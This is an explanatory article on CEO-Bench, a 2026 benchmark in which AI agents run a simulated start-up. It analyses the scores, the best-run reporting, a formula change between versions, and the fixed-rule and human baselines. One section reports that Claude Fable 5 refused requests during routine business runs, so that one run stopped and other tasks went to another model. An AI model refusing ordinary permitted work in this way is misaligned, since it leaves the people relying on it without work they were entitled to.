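# CEO-Bench: the 2026 experiment on whether AI can replace a boss

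## What the researchers tested, and what "replacing a boss" can mean

CEO-Bench is a test in which an AI system runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. Haozhe Chen, Karthik Narasimhan and Zhuang Liu of Princeton University first posted it on 16 June 2026. On 2 July, the Swiss news site watson.ch covered it in *Kann KI deinen Chef ersetzen?* ("Can AI replace your boss?"), which described it as a new kind of comparison test in which AI agents run a start-up (Schurter, 2026).

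*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tested 16 AI models on running a company that started with $1 million. Most either bankrupted the company or ended with less than they started with. Three ended their best attempt with more, and the highest total was $12.6 million. None matched a fixed set of rules for running the company without AI, which finished with $15.8 million.

Those figures come from the revised paper of 22 July. The first version, which readers saw in early July, was better for the models, with three beating the recipe, as The Decoder reported in *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*. How much either result applies to a real boss depends on what "boss" and "replace" mean.

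### Models, agents and long tasks

A language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, is an AI system that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce text and computer code. When asked a question, it answers and stops. An agent is a language model that works over many steps, using a tool, reading the result and then choosing its next action. The agents in CEO-Bench act by writing and running short programs. These programs can call any of 34 tools, including one that sets prices and one that searches the company's records of orders, subscriptions and support tickets.

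The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. Chen and colleagues' harness erases the agent's record of its own actions at the start of every simulated week. Only the standing instructions and a notes file remain, so the agent has to write down anything about this month's pricing that it will need to know next month.

A benchmark is a fixed test that researchers use to compare models. In CEO-Bench, every model takes over the same company, NovaMind, with $1 million in cash and no customers. The score is the company's cash at the end of the run. If the balance drops below zero, NovaMind is bankrupt and the run ends early. Each model got three runs, and the headline figures come from its best one.

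Many earlier benchmarks gave agents short jobs, such as fixing a reported bug in a program or following a customer-service policy in a chat. These jobs have a clear goal, and the agent soon finds out whether it succeeded. In a long-horizon task, many decisions build on each other and their effects appear much later.

Suppose the agent raises the price of NovaMind's middle subscription plan from $18 to $25 a month. (Both prices come from lists that the researchers tried out for their fixed recipe.) Each simulated customer has a budget ceiling and, below it, a personal curve that sets how good the product must be at each price, with higher prices requiring a better product. When the next bill is due, the simulator checks whether any plan is within the customer's budget and good enough for its price. If so, the customer pays. Otherwise, the customer cancels, and this loss of customers is called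 churn.

The agent can measure the effects described so far, but the others take longer to appear. The simulator computes satisfaction as the quality a customer perceives minus the quality that customer requires at the current price. It averages the result over time, so after a price rise the satisfaction of the customers who stay falls gradually. Lower satisfaction holds back NovaMind's reputation, and cancellations damage it directly. Reputation multiplies the number of prospective customers that each advertising dollar brings in. A price rise that lifts revenue this month can therefore reduce the number of prospective customers months later, when the agent may have changed many other things.

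The agent sees payments, cancellations, support tickets and complaints on a simulated social network, but never budgets, curves or satisfaction. A competitor's new product or a weakening economy would produce much the same signals as a price that is too high.

### Which boss?

The German headline uses *deinen Chef*, and *Chef* can mean either the head of the company or the person one reports to. Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten, a German business newspaper, uses *Chef* interchangeably with *Vorgesetzter*, a direct superior, in two versions of the same headline. The article, *KI ersetzt Chef?*, covers a finding from the industry association Bitkom that 29 percent of employees think AI could replace their *Chef*.

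The English word "boss" is just as loose. It covers both the chief executive, who sets a company's course and allocates its money, and the line manager, who directs, assesses and looks after particular employees. One person probably does both jobs in a firm of five, but in a firm of five thousand most people have little to do with the chief executive, so "your boss" most naturally means the line manager. The headline addresses employees like these, who are wondering about their own boss.

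CEO-Bench tests an AI as chief executive of NovaMind, a company with no employees to lead. Chen and colleagues list every command available to the agent. It can set prices, quotas and discounts, buy advertising, post on social media, pay for market research, start research projects, rent server capacity and negotiate with corporate customers. It has no command for hiring or dismissing people, assigning work or settling disputes.

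NovaMind, the simulated company, has budgets instead of staff. Daily spending on development improves the product, but with diminishing returns, because each day's gain is proportional to log(1 + spending/constant). For development aimed at one group of customers the constant is $5,000, so an agent that doubles its daily budget from $5,000 to $10,000 gets not quite 60 percent more improvement. The researchers explain the diminishing returns partly by "coordination overhead", the effort of getting engineers to work together. Customer support works in a similar way, with more money closing more tickets. The simulation therefore represents the difficulty of managing people as diminishing returns on spending, and leaves out employees who might resign, hide bad news or need a reason to care about the product.

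Chen and colleagues' description of the agent as "facing the same challenges as a human CEO" is therefore too strong. NovaMind's agent faces many of the same commercial challenges, but it has no colleagues, whereas a chief executive also works through other people. Some researchers put that at the centre of the job. Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* that the defining feature of executive decisions is the need to reconcile conflicting advice from colleagues who each know something different, such as a finance chief worried about cash and a technology chief who wants to invest.

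Other experiments do put real or simulated people under an AI manager. In *YC-Bench*, another simulated start-up, the agent manages employees. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reports on a real shop under AI management that lost money but had contented staff.

### What counts as replacing?

The $7 price rise also helps with the other word in the headline.

An AI might do some of the chief executive's tasks. For example, it could go through the subscription records, estimate how many customers would cancel at $25, and draft the announcement. The chief executive would then read all this and decide, so they would have less to do but keep their role.

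Or the AI might make the decision under human supervision. It picks $25 and the date, and a person either has to approve the change beforehand or can reverse it afterwards. How much of the job the person still does depends on how closely they check the AI's decisions. Someone who approves forty such changes in a morning with little scrutiny keeps little of the job beyond the power to veto.

The AI might instead hold the post itself. It would then raise the price on its own authority, and the rest of the company would carry out the decision, with no human chief executive behind it. If many customers left, the owners would have the AI to blame, though it is unclear what blaming it would mean. At least one firm wants to try something close to this. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), the start-up Skyfall AI intends to acquire a business and give an AI real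 authority to run it, with the task of doubling its revenue.

CEO-Bench does not fit neatly under any of these. When the agent calls the pricing tool, the price changes, and no human approves the change or can reverse it. The agent is as free to act as someone who holds the post, but its position is otherwise different, since NovaMind has no owners who could dismiss the agent and no courts or regulators to answer to. The researchers deliberately left out legal compliance, security and raising money from investors to keep down the cost of each run.

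The scores measure how well an agent makes decisions when nobody corrects it. Because that condition is demanding, a bankruptcy is weak evidence about the more modest kinds of replacement. A person who checked NovaMind's accounts once a month might have stopped some of the failing runs in time, but the experiment did not test this, so the number is unknown.

The agents were also better at doing the tasks than at making the decisions. Chen and colleagues found that most agents could issue valid commands and query the database properly, and that the strongest wrote elaborate programs to forecast cash. But most agents could not keep to a coherent strategy from month to month. A model that fails as NovaMind's sole decision-maker might still prepare a good analysis of a price rise for somebody else to act on.

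### The question behind the test

Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) wanted to study a more general ability than doing a boss's job. In *CEO-Bench*, the web page that accompanies their paper, they observe that today's agents carry out individual tasks, and predict that tomorrow's will steer whole organisations toward long-term goals. They call the missing ability "steering intelligence". They ask whether an agent can keep moving toward a distant goal through a long chain of uncertain decisions, when each decision changes the situation in which it makes the next.

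The researchers break the ability down into four skills: planning far ahead without knowing what will happen, extracting information from noisy evidence, adapting as the world changes, and coordinating many activities toward one goal. The price rise requires all four. The agent has to guess how much customers will pay, wait to see the results, allow for what competitors do in the meantime, and make sure that product quality, support and advertising suit the new $25 price.

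Chen and colleagues chose a start-up largely because its parts depend on one another, so an agent cannot get one decision right and ignore the rest. Feedback is also delayed, since revenue comes in on billing days, research takes days to weeks, and mistakes show up later as churn. The market changes too, as customers grow more demanding and the economy goes through booms and slumps. They considered earlier long simulations too undemanding in these respects. In the best known, Vending-Bench, an agent runs a vending machine, which they saw as a narrow set of decisions in a largely stable setting. A company is also easy to score, because the cash it has at the end is a single number and nobody has to judge the agent's strategy.

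The researchers chose running a start-up as an example of a long-horizon task. A long expedition or a hospital building programme would call on the same four skills, so their question isn't specific to companies. A headline about replacing bosses presents the example as the subject of the research.

The researchers' own illustration shows how much of a chief executive's work the simulation leaves out. The project page opens with Apple in 1997, ninety days from bankruptcy, when Steve Jobs drew a grid of four boxes (consumer and professional, desktop and portable) and decided that Apple would make only products that fitted them. Apple dropped products and broke up teams. The agent running NovaMind can focus in a similar way by concentrating on a few of the simulation's 26 customer groups. But it cannot choose what to build or break up teams, because the simulation represents the product only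 by a measure of quality and has no teams. The researchers say they limited the product to quality because they found no reliable way to evaluate a model's proposals for qualitative changes to it.

Three other tests have nearly the same name, so anyone looking up results should check which test they belong to. Dai and colleagues also named theirs CEO-BENCH in June 2026; in it, five models divide money among business units in 13 scenarios. In September, *Introducing CEO Bench* (Weichsel, 2026) presented a test by the company Turing that consists of finance and operations work inside a fictional sleep-products firm. dave.engineer's *CEO Bench* scores models' written answers to questions about executive leadership.

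## How the AI models did

In the results of 22 July 2026, four of the 16 AI models bankrupted NovaMind in all three of their runs.

Chen and colleagues used seed 42 for every run. A seed is a number that fixes a simulation's random events so that anyone can repeat them. The researchers also set each model to its highest reasoning effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning before it acts, so a low setting does not explain a poor score.

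Each model's headline figure comes from the best of its three runs. If at least one run avoided bankruptcy, the best run is the one that ended with the most cash. If all three went bankrupt, it is the one that lasted longest.

### The scores of 22 July 2026

| Model | Cash after best run | Bankrupt runs | Mean days survived | Average cash over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 | more than 333 | $4.2 to $8.4 million |
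| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 | about 293 | $3.8 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 | more than 333 | $0.8 to $1.6 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,346 | 0 of 3 | 500 | at most $365,346 |
| Four other models | $0 | 3 of 3 | under 500 | $0 |

The cash and bankruptcy figures are from the revised paper by Chen and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from those figures, counting each bankrupt run as $0. For example, Claude Fable 5 completed two 500-day runs, so its average survival must be above 333 days. Its second-best run ended with between $0 and $12.63 million, which gives the range for its average cash.

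The table leaves out eight models. Like Qwen, each finished at least one run with money left, but never as much as it started with.

### One good run out of three

GPT-5.6 Sol's score, which looks close to Fable 5's, comes from the best of its three runs. The other two went bankrupt around day 190, so its average is only about $3.8 million and its median result is a bankruptcy. On this record, someone who handed Sol the company once would have been more likely to lose everything than to make money.

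Reporting the best run favours erratic models. A model that ended every run with $4 million would do better than Sol on average but rank far below Sol in the table. If a model bankrupts NovaMind in two runs out of three on average, the probability that all three of its runs fail is (2/3)³, or about 30 percent. The other 70 percent of the time, at least one run survives, and the table would show that run instead of the bankruptcies.

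Fable 5 leads Sol by either measure. Fable 5's average would be $4.2 million even if its second-best run ended with almost nothing. Opus 4.8 looks much weaker when judged by its average, which is at most $1.6 million and could be below the $1 million it started with.

It is reasonable to report the best run, because the researchers wanted to know whether agents can steer a company at all, and one success shows that a model can find a strategy that works. An average mixes that ability with reliability. But reliability matters at least as much to anyone thinking of replacing a boss, because a real company can't restart from day one after a bankruptcy.

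Chen and colleagues plot all three runs for every model and have published the complete logs. They write that even the strongest models fail to make a profit consistently, but news reports tend to repeat the single best number.

### Three attempts at the same market

A fixed seed makes the comparison between models fairer because no model gets an easier market by chance. The simulator uses separate random generators for its different parts, so an agent's actions in one area do not affect the random events in another. For instance, two agents that pay for market research discover new customer groups in the same order, whatever else they have done.

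The markets still differ from run to run because competitors respond partly to the agent's own product improvements. An agent that invests heavily in the general product can provoke stronger competition than one that doesn't.

A model's three runs share the same seed and starting conditions, so the differences between them must start with the model. Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same model facing the same first week can write a different program and set a different price. These small differences then build up over 500 days. Sol finished one run with more than $11 million and went bankrupt in the other two.

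Three runs on seed 42 cannot show how a model would do in a different market. In seed 42, a competitor might launch a better product at a moment that happens to suit Fable 5's habits. With another seed, the launch would come at a different time, and the ranking might change. Repeating seed 42 a hundred times would only measure the models' consistency in that one market more precisely.

Three runs is also a small sample for estimating how often a model goes bankrupt. If two models each went bankrupt in half of their runs on average, their bankruptcy counts over three runs would still differ 69 percent of the time. The difference between one bankruptcy for Fable 5 and two for Sol is therefore very weak evidence that Fable 5 is safer.

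Qwen's record of no bankruptcies in three runs could also be luck. A model that goes bankrupt 60 percent of the time would still survive three runs in a row about once in sixteen tries, and the researchers tested 16 models.

The big gaps are more reliable. In the June results, xAI's Grok 4.20 never lasted beyond day 37, while Claude Opus 4.8 reached day 500 in all three runs. Luck is unlikely to explain a difference that large, at least on this seed.

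More runs might cost less than one would expect. Chen and colleagues put the cost of Opus 4.8's best June run at $213.41 in model usage fees. At that price, three runs on each of ten seeds would cost about $6,400. GPT-5.5's best run cost $200.49. Grok's cost 75 cents, mostly because its company failed so quickly.

### Reaching day 500 with less money

Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt and survived more days on average than any other model in the table above. But even in its best run, it lost 63 percent of the company's initial $1 million.

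Claude Opus 4.7 had done much the same in June, surviving all three runs and finishing the best of them with $389,959. These cautious models rank above Sol by survival but far below it by cash in the best run. A lender might care most about bankruptcies, while an investor with shares in fifty start-ups might accept two failures for one large success.

Cash partway through a run can also mislead. GPT-5.5's best run in June was down to roughly $430,000 by day 30 because the agent was spending on advertising, development and server capacity, but it finished with $21.3 million. In July the same model had as much as $6.58 million at one point, yet none of its runs ended with as much as the $1 million it started with.

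The final score also leaves out what the company would be worth to a buyer, because it counts only cash. Opus 4.8 built a large customer base early in its best run, then lost every customer partway through. It still counts as one of only three models that made money because of the cash it had left on day 500, though the owner of a real business would hardly consider that a success.

### Why the June scores were higher

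An early text of the paper by Chen and colleagues scored ten models:

| Model, June 2026 | Cash after best run | Bankrupt runs | Mean days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.78 million | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.30 million | 2 of 3 | 334 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $389,959 | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $98,050 | 1 of 3 | 343 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $69,766 | 2 of 3 | 282 |
| GLM 5.1 | $0 | 3 of 3 | 215 |
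| Gemini 3 Flash | $0 | 3 of 3 | 154 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0 | 3 of 3 | 145 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0 | 3 of 3 | 114 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 | 28 |

The survival averages are best treated as rough. If Kimi K2.6 went bankrupt in only one of its three runs, the other two lasted 500 days, and the third must have ended on day 29 to give the average of 343. Those runs would have a standard deviation (a measure of how much the runs differ) of more than 200 days, but the paper gives 110. At least one of the reported numbers must be wrong, unless a run stopped early for a reason other than bankruptcy.

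The project page listed a third successful model, Claude Fable 5. The Decoder counted fourteen models and reported Fable 5's best result as $47.15 million. All three successful models beat the fixed rule's $15.76 million, so early reports that the rule beat nearly all the models were accurate until the revision of 22 July.

GPT-5.5 also dropped off the list of successful models, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model from the same company, joined it. More importantly, the same models scored far lower than before. Fable 5's best result fell by 73 percent, Opus 4.8's by 91 percent, and GPT-5.5's by more than 95 percent, from $21.3 million to less than $1 million. Opus 4.8, which had survived every run in June, went bankrupt once.

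Chen and colleagues do not explain the drop. Bad luck could explain why one model did worse on a second set of three runs, but it is unlikely to explain why all three June leaders fell so far. A change in the simulator is more plausible, and the equations do contain one involving usage quotas.

NovaMind sells subscriptions to an AI product, and the agent sets how much customers on each plan can use it in a billing period. A low limit saves money because the company pays for the computing power behind every use, but it annoys customers who need more.

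The June formula subtracted points from the quality a customer perceived when a quota was too small. The deduction grew with the shortfall, up to a fixed maximum. The revised formula instead multiplies the entire perceived quality by a factor when the quota falls short.

In a hypothetical example, a customer requires a quality of 6, the product is worth 10 to them, and the quota is much too small. If the June rules subtract 3 points for the shortfall, the customer perceives a quality of 7 and stays. If the July rules halve the quality instead, the customer perceives 5 and cancels. Improving the product to 11 would raise the perceived quality to 8 under the June rules but only to 5.5 under the July rules, which is still too low to keep the customer. An agent could therefore make up for a small quota with a good enough product under the June rules, but this became much harder under the July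 rules.

Low quotas could save a lot of money. The researchers estimated that computing power would make up 72 percent of NovaMind's costs if it served its whole market. An agent that had learned in June to save on computing power would have had a lot to lose from the new formula.

This may be why the scores fell, but it is a guess. Testing it would mean checking the June logs to see whether the best runs relied on tight quotas. The fixed rule's result is the same in both versions, which fits this explanation if the rule's quotas were generous enough that its customers never ran short. But the result would also be the same if the researchers had not run the rule again.

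Whatever the cause, June and July scores should not be ranked together. Comparing Fable 5's $47.15 million from June with Sol's $11.31 million from July would make Fable 5 look four times as good, but in the July results its best run is about 12 percent ahead.

### When Fable 5 refused to continue

Refusals also complicate Fable 5's June score. In a note on their project page, Chen and colleagues report that one of its three runs stopped because the model declined to carry out a request. In the other two, some requests that Fable 5 refused went to Opus 4.8 instead.

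The $47.15 million was therefore the joint result of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was also strong, with the second-best June score on its own. Without a count of the requests it handled, nobody can tell how much of the result to credit to Fable 5. A few routine database queries would hardly matter, but a pricing decision in the first month might have shaped the whole run.

The same problem affects the project page's claim that Fable 5 is the only model to finish above $1 million in more than one run. Fable 5 had only two finished runs, and both included help from Opus 4.8.

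The note gives no reason for the refusals. A model has no obvious reason to object to setting subscription prices, but the agent does all its work by writing and running code, and some of that code may have resembled something the model's safeguards were meant to block. In a test of programming tasks, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) remark that Fable 5's successor "does security work now", which suggests that the original refused some of it. It is unknown whether anything similar happened at NovaMind.

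Refusals matter in a test like this because if an agent stops answering in week 30, customers still expect support and the servers still cost money. A refusal is also a different kind of failure from a bad decision, and a single cash figure doesn't show which one occurred. Chen and colleagues mention no refusals in the revised paper, so it is unclear whether Fable 5 managed all its July runs alone.

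### Models released since July

The newest known CEO-Bench scores date from 22 July 2026. By December they were more than four months old, and the companies behind the leading models had released newer ones. Kryukov and Petrov date the release of Claude Fable 5.1 to 1 September. Claude Opus 5, also missing from the July table, was already available by then.

Results on other tests suggest that these models might do better. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Opus 5 outperforms Fable 5 on two tests of office work by agents. It also scored 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which rates how efficiently agents work out the rules of unfamiliar games. GPT-5.6 Sol, the runner-up on CEO-Bench in July, scored 7.8 percent. An agent at NovaMind also has to work out hidden rules, such as what each group of customers will pay, so the ARC-AGI-3 result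 seems more relevant than most.

These numbers are still a poor basis for a forecast. In June, Opus 4.8 finished its best run with about 70 times as much cash as Opus 4.7, although the change from 4.7 to 4.8 looks like a small update. In July, Opus 4.8's score fell by nine tenths, even though the model's name hadn't changed. Cash compounds over 500 days, so a modest difference in skill or in the simulator can produce a huge difference in the final balance. Opus 5 might comfortably pass $15.76 million, or it might go bankrupt in two runs out of three, as Sol did.

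Newer models could make CEO-Bench cheaper to run. On 63 runs of programming tasks, Kryukov and Petrov found that Fable 5.1 solved 58 and Fable 5 solved 57, but the newer model's runs cost $75 in total, compared with $146 for the older one. If the saving carried over to CEO-Bench, researchers could test about twice as many seeds for the same money.

Some September results under the name "CEO Bench" come from an unrelated test by Turing. Weichsel (2026) describes more than 500 tasks in that test, 40 of which Turing had scored at release. A high score on it does not show whether a model could keep NovaMind solvent for 500 days.

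## What the scores are compared with: a fixed rule, an estimated maximum and no human

In the July results, the best model's balance was $12.63 million. The fixed rule, which The Decoder called "the most telling comparison", produced $15.76 million.

The CEO-Bench paper has no evidence about how a competent boss would do at running NovaMind. It does show AI agents losing to a simple rule, but how much that means depends on how the researchers arrived at the rule. Both points bear on the argument that AI cannot yet do a boss's job because the agents lose to a rule that a competent boss would beat. That argument also assumes that running NovaMind is a fair sample of a boss's work, which is a separate question.

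### How the rule runs NovaMind

The rule prices NovaMind's three subscription plans at $12, $25 and $55 a month on the first day and never changes those prices. Each plan also gets a fixed usage quota and a fixed model tier, which determines how good the AI behind the plan is.

Under the rule, the company targets only one of the 26 customer groups, labeled S1. Every day it spends $6,000 on improving the product for S1 and $200 on improving it for everyone. From day 20 it also spends $750 a day on advertising to S1. The operations budget, which pays for customer support and reliable service, is $100 a day or five cents per subscriber, whichever is higher.

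Once a week, the rule moves server capacity at most one step toward the cheapest level at which recent usage would take up no more than 80 percent of capacity.

As its only safeguard, the rule stops spending on development and advertising if cash falls to $100,000 or below. This probably never happened on seed 42, since a version with a $300,000 threshold produced the same result.

Before server and computing costs, this spending comes to about $7,000 a day, or about $200,000 over the first 30 days and roughly $3.5 million over the whole run. Claude Fable 5 spent more aggressively in its best July run, and its cash was down to about $626,000 by day 30.

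### Twenty-four rehearsals

Chen and colleagues chose this recipe from 24 combinations of two price lists, two rules for choosing customers, three levels of spending and two cash thresholds. They played each combination through all 500 days and reported the one that ended with the most cash.

They did this on seed 42, the same seed the models faced, so the winning combination suits that particular market, including the dates when competitors launch better products. A model starts its first week without this preparation, and nothing carries over from its first run to its second.

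Each model's headline score is also a best result, but from three attempts rather than 24. If luck alone decided the results and they followed a bell curve, the best of three independent attempts would lie about 0.8 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 24 about 1.9. These figures only illustrate the direction of the bias, because the 24 combinations were not independent and some were surely better than others for reasons other than luck.

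Its size is unknown because the researchers do not report what the losing combinations earned. Fable 5's best run reached 80 percent of the winning rule's total. If most of the 24 ended above $12.63 million, almost any sensible fixed rule would have beaten Fable 5. If most went bankrupt, the rule's victory owes much to the combination the researchers chose.

The rule also uses simulator data that agents cannot see. Each advertising channel attracts a different number of prospective customers from each group, and the simulator stores these yields in a table. The rule looks up the best channel for S1 in that table, while agents have to try the five channels and work out the yields from the company's records.

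This advantage may be small. An agent could split the rule's $750 a day evenly among the five channels for four weeks and compare the results. That would cost $21,000, about 2 percent of the starting cash, and some of the advertising would bring in customers anyway. The comparison would be noisy, but a large difference between channels should show up.

The choice of options to test probably helped more. Both rules for choosing customers start with S1, one of 26 groups in the market. The people who chose the options also built the market, so even the worst of the 24 combinations may reflect knowledge that an agent would have to pay for.

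The rule's split of development spending also fits the simulator well. When competitors respond to NovaMind's general improvements, they raise the expectations of every customer group. When they respond to improvements for one group, they affect only that group. The rule spends $30 on improvements for S1 for every $1 on general development, so competitors have very little to copy that would raise expectations across the market. Agents could work this out only by watching the market react.

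The researchers could easily produce a fairer version of the rule by choosing the best combination on other seeds, fixing it, and then running it on seed 42 and a few dozen new ones. This would cost almost nothing because the rule makes no calls to a language model. Running the agents on more seeds would cost more, though *YC-Bench*, the simulated start-up with employees, tested each of its 12 models on three seeds.

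### What the rule leaves unused

In other ways the rule is at a severe disadvantage. It does no market research, offers no discounts, posts nothing on social media and never negotiates with large business customers. It needs only about nine of the 34 tools. Its prices and daily spending on S1 stay the same even when a competitor launches a better product or the economy weakens.

The rule's biggest omission is large business customers, who account for $4.76 billion of the $6.69 billion (71 percent) that the researchers estimate the whole market could pay. The rule earned its $15.76 million from a single customer group, without selling to any large businesses.

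An agent could also have reproduced most of the rule with a short program of the kind that most agents wrote without trouble. It could have set the three prices, fixed the budgets, written a few lines to adjust server capacity and then advanced the simulation week by week. It would have had to discover the best advertising channel, but everything else was available from the first day.

The July result shows that the agents searched poorly for a strategy in an unfamiliar market. Sixteen models had three attempts each, and none found a strategy as profitable as a fixed rule that fits in a paragraph. But a rule that is simple to follow can be hard to find, and the researchers needed 24 full rehearsals to settle on this one. The result is therefore much weaker evidence that the agents would lose to a fixed rule that somebody had to choose in advance.

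It also depends on the version of the test, since three models beat the rule in June.

### Where the $2.2 billion comes from

Chen and colleagues estimate that a run could end with at most about $2.2 billion. The rule's total is 0.7 percent of that, which seems to somewhat support the belief that a good human boss would beat the rule.

To reach the estimate, the researchers assume that NovaMind wins every available customer in all 26 groups, charges each group the highest price it will bear and loses nobody. Customers pay on 16 billing days, from day 30 to day 480. The researchers then subtract the costs:

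| Item | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Subscription revenue | 6,690.0 |
| Starting cash | 1.0 |
| Computing power for customers' use | −1,554.0 |
| Development for particular customer groups | −423.6 |
| Advertising | −114.8 |
| All other costs | −72.3 |
| Cash before the discount | 4,526.3 |
| Cash after multiplying by 0.49 | about 2,218 |

The researchers round the last figure to $2.2 billion. The same calculation in one line is (6,690 + 1 − 2,164.7) × 0.49.

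The factor of 0.49 allows for customers who leave over unresolved problems, slow negotiations with business customers, and delays in winning customers. Chen and colleagues say they chose it to make the estimate conservative, but they do not derive it from the simulator. The estimate would be $1.1 billion with a factor of 0.25 and $3.6 billion with a factor of 0.8.

The researchers apply the factor to the cash left after costs, which assumes that friction would shrink every cost along with the revenue. But some costs would stay the same, since developing the product costs as much for half the customers as for all of them. If only revenue and computing costs fell to 49 percent, the result would be about $1.9 billion.

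A bigger problem is that NovaMind could not pay for this plan. In the researchers' calculation, all ten research projects start on day 1, at a total cost of $9.2 million. Development for particular customer groups costs an average of about $850,000 a day, general development another $40,000 and server capacity about $75,000. Even without the research projects, advertising or server capacity, the company would use up its $1 million on the second day.

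The first subscription payments in the calculation arrive on day 30. By then, development and server capacity would have cost about $29 million, and the research projects would add up to $9.2 million more. NovaMind has no way to raise money, so the plan behind the $2.2 billion would bankrupt it almost at once.

The researchers call the figure a rough calculation of headroom, not a proven strategy, and acknowledge that it leaves out cash-flow constraints. Those constraints are much of the difficulty, because an agent has to fund each stage of growth with money earned in the stage before. To turn $1 million into $2.2 billion in 500 days at a steady rate, it would have to double its cash about every 45 days. The rule's result corresponds to doubling about every 126 days.

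"Upper bound" is also a loose name for the $2.2 billion figure. A run could in principle end higher if it met less friction than the researchers assumed. Their revenue estimate leaves out income from the advertisements that NovaMind can show inside its product. They also picked the best plan from a small set, so a better one may exist.

The estimate does show that the simulated market is large, so an agent that stops growing at $12 million has not run out of customers. But it doesn't show how much a skilled player starting with $1 million could earn, so we can't conclude that the best model achieved less than 1 percent of what was possible. The limit for such a player might be $100 million or $1 billion. The fixed rule proves only that $15.76 million is within reach on seed 42.

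### What an idle company would end with

A boss should at least do better than one who does nothing. Thirteen of the 16 models finished their best July run with less than the $1 million they started with, which suggests that the company would have been better off without the models' decisions.

Chen and colleagues don't report a run in which the agent does nothing, but the result can be worked out from their equations. New customers come from advertising and from recommendations by existing subscribers. NovaMind starts with no subscribers, so if it also buys no advertising, the expected number of new customers is zero every day, whatever competitors and the economy do. It earns nothing, and it pays nothing for computing power because nobody uses the product.

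If the agent also sets every other budget to zero, the only remaining cost is server capacity. An idle company would end with $1 million minus 500 times the daily price of the smallest capacity level. The equations give that price only as a symbol. The company would finish with $950,000 if the price were $100 a day and $500,000 if it were $1,000, and it would go bankrupt at anything above $2,000.

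Qwen 3.7 Max ended its best run with $365,346. A company that did nothing would have ended with more if the smallest level of server capacity costs less than about $1,270 a day. At any price below $2,000 a day, it would have beaten the four models that went bankrupt in every run. If capacity is cheap enough, it might have come fourth in the July ranking, behind the three models that made money.

That would reflect badly on the other 13, with two qualifications. The $1 million line used in news reports is a slightly too strict test of whether an agent did better than doing nothing, because an idle company would probably end below it. A start-up also has to spend money before it can earn any. An agent that loses $600,000 trying to build a business has failed, but it has attempted the task, whereas an idle agent would never get a customer.

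The comparison is still useful to an owner, who wants to know whether $1 million would be safer left in an account than given to one of these agents. Running the idle company once, without any AI, would answer that for seed 42.

### Would a competent boss beat the rule?

Chen and colleagues write that the agent faces the same challenges as a human chief executive, but they report no human score for NovaMind, and none is known from anyone else. A person might do far better than $15.76 million by winning the large business customers that the rule does not target, or might overspend on advertising in the second month and go bankrupt, as many of the agents did.

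The nearest evidence comes from *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents, a fixed rule and three people ran a simulated online shop for 365 simulated days. Each started with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan security deposit, could list up to 50 products, and had to choose suppliers, set prices and deal with late deliveries and refunds. None of the three people had run an online shop before. Researchers at Cambridge have also had people play a business simulation alongside an AI.

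The human beginners finished with average net assets of about 217,600 yuan. That was more than three and a half times the average for the best AI configuration, Qwen 3.7 Max with a harness called Hermes (about 59,500 yuan), and almost nine times the average for the rule (about 24,500 yuan).

This supports the idea that a competent person can beat a simple rule. But it undermines the argument about bosses, because the agents' results against the rule were a poor guide to their results against people. Shi and colleagues tested eight models with two harnesses each. Ten of the 16 combinations beat the rule, so most of the agents would have looked like competent shopkeepers if the study had included only that comparison, but all 16 finished far behind the human average.

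The explanation may be that the shop's rule was easier to beat. It checks the shop once a day, removes products that have stopped selling or have supplier problems, and fills the empty places from a daily market report. NovaMind's rule is the winner of 24 rehearsals. Qwen 3.7 Max more than doubled the shop rule's result when it used Hermes, but NovaMind's rule ended with 43 times as much cash as Qwen's best run. The tasks and harnesses differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but how hard a fixed rule is to beat clearly depends on who designs it and how.

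The people in the shop experiment also worked harder than most of the agents. They used the shop's tools about 8,300 times on average, compared with about 1,400 for the best AI configuration, and had nearly five times as many orders at a lower profit margin. Effort can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol used the tools about 7,300 times with the simpler of the two harnesses and still finished with only about 40,900 yuan.

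Three people are a small sample, and a shop that resells other firms' products is a simpler business than NovaMind. The result makes it more plausible, but still far from certain, that a good chief executive would beat $15.76 million.

A proper human test of CEO-Bench would be hard to organise because agents run NovaMind by writing programs and database queries, which many chief executives cannot do. These executives would need either a dashboard that gave them the same information and powers as the agents, or an assistant to write the code. If the assistant also gave advice, the test would compare an agent with a small team.

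Repeated runs would also complicate a comparison with people, because a model starts each run with no memory of its earlier attempts, whereas a person who went bankrupt on day 190 would remember why. Each person should therefore play a given seed only once. Three human runs would then come from three different people, so the fairest comparison would use the average or the median for both sides rather than the best run.

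The players would also need a reason to try. A run lasts about 71 weeks of simulated time, so at one hour per simulated week it would take nearly two working weeks. Someone playing for a flat fee might stop concentrating by the third day. A bonus based on the final balance would keep them interested but might encourage gambling. The researchers would have to recruit experienced founders as well as beginners, because the first volunteers to sign up could have a very different level of skill from "a competent boss".

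The most useful version for judging whether AI can replace a boss would add a third group, made up of people who run NovaMind with help from an AI agent. A firm considering replacing its boss today could instead give the boss the same agent. If people with an agent earned much more than the agent alone, there would be a commercial reason to keep the human, even in a simulation with no staff to manage.

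## What separated the stronger agents from the weaker

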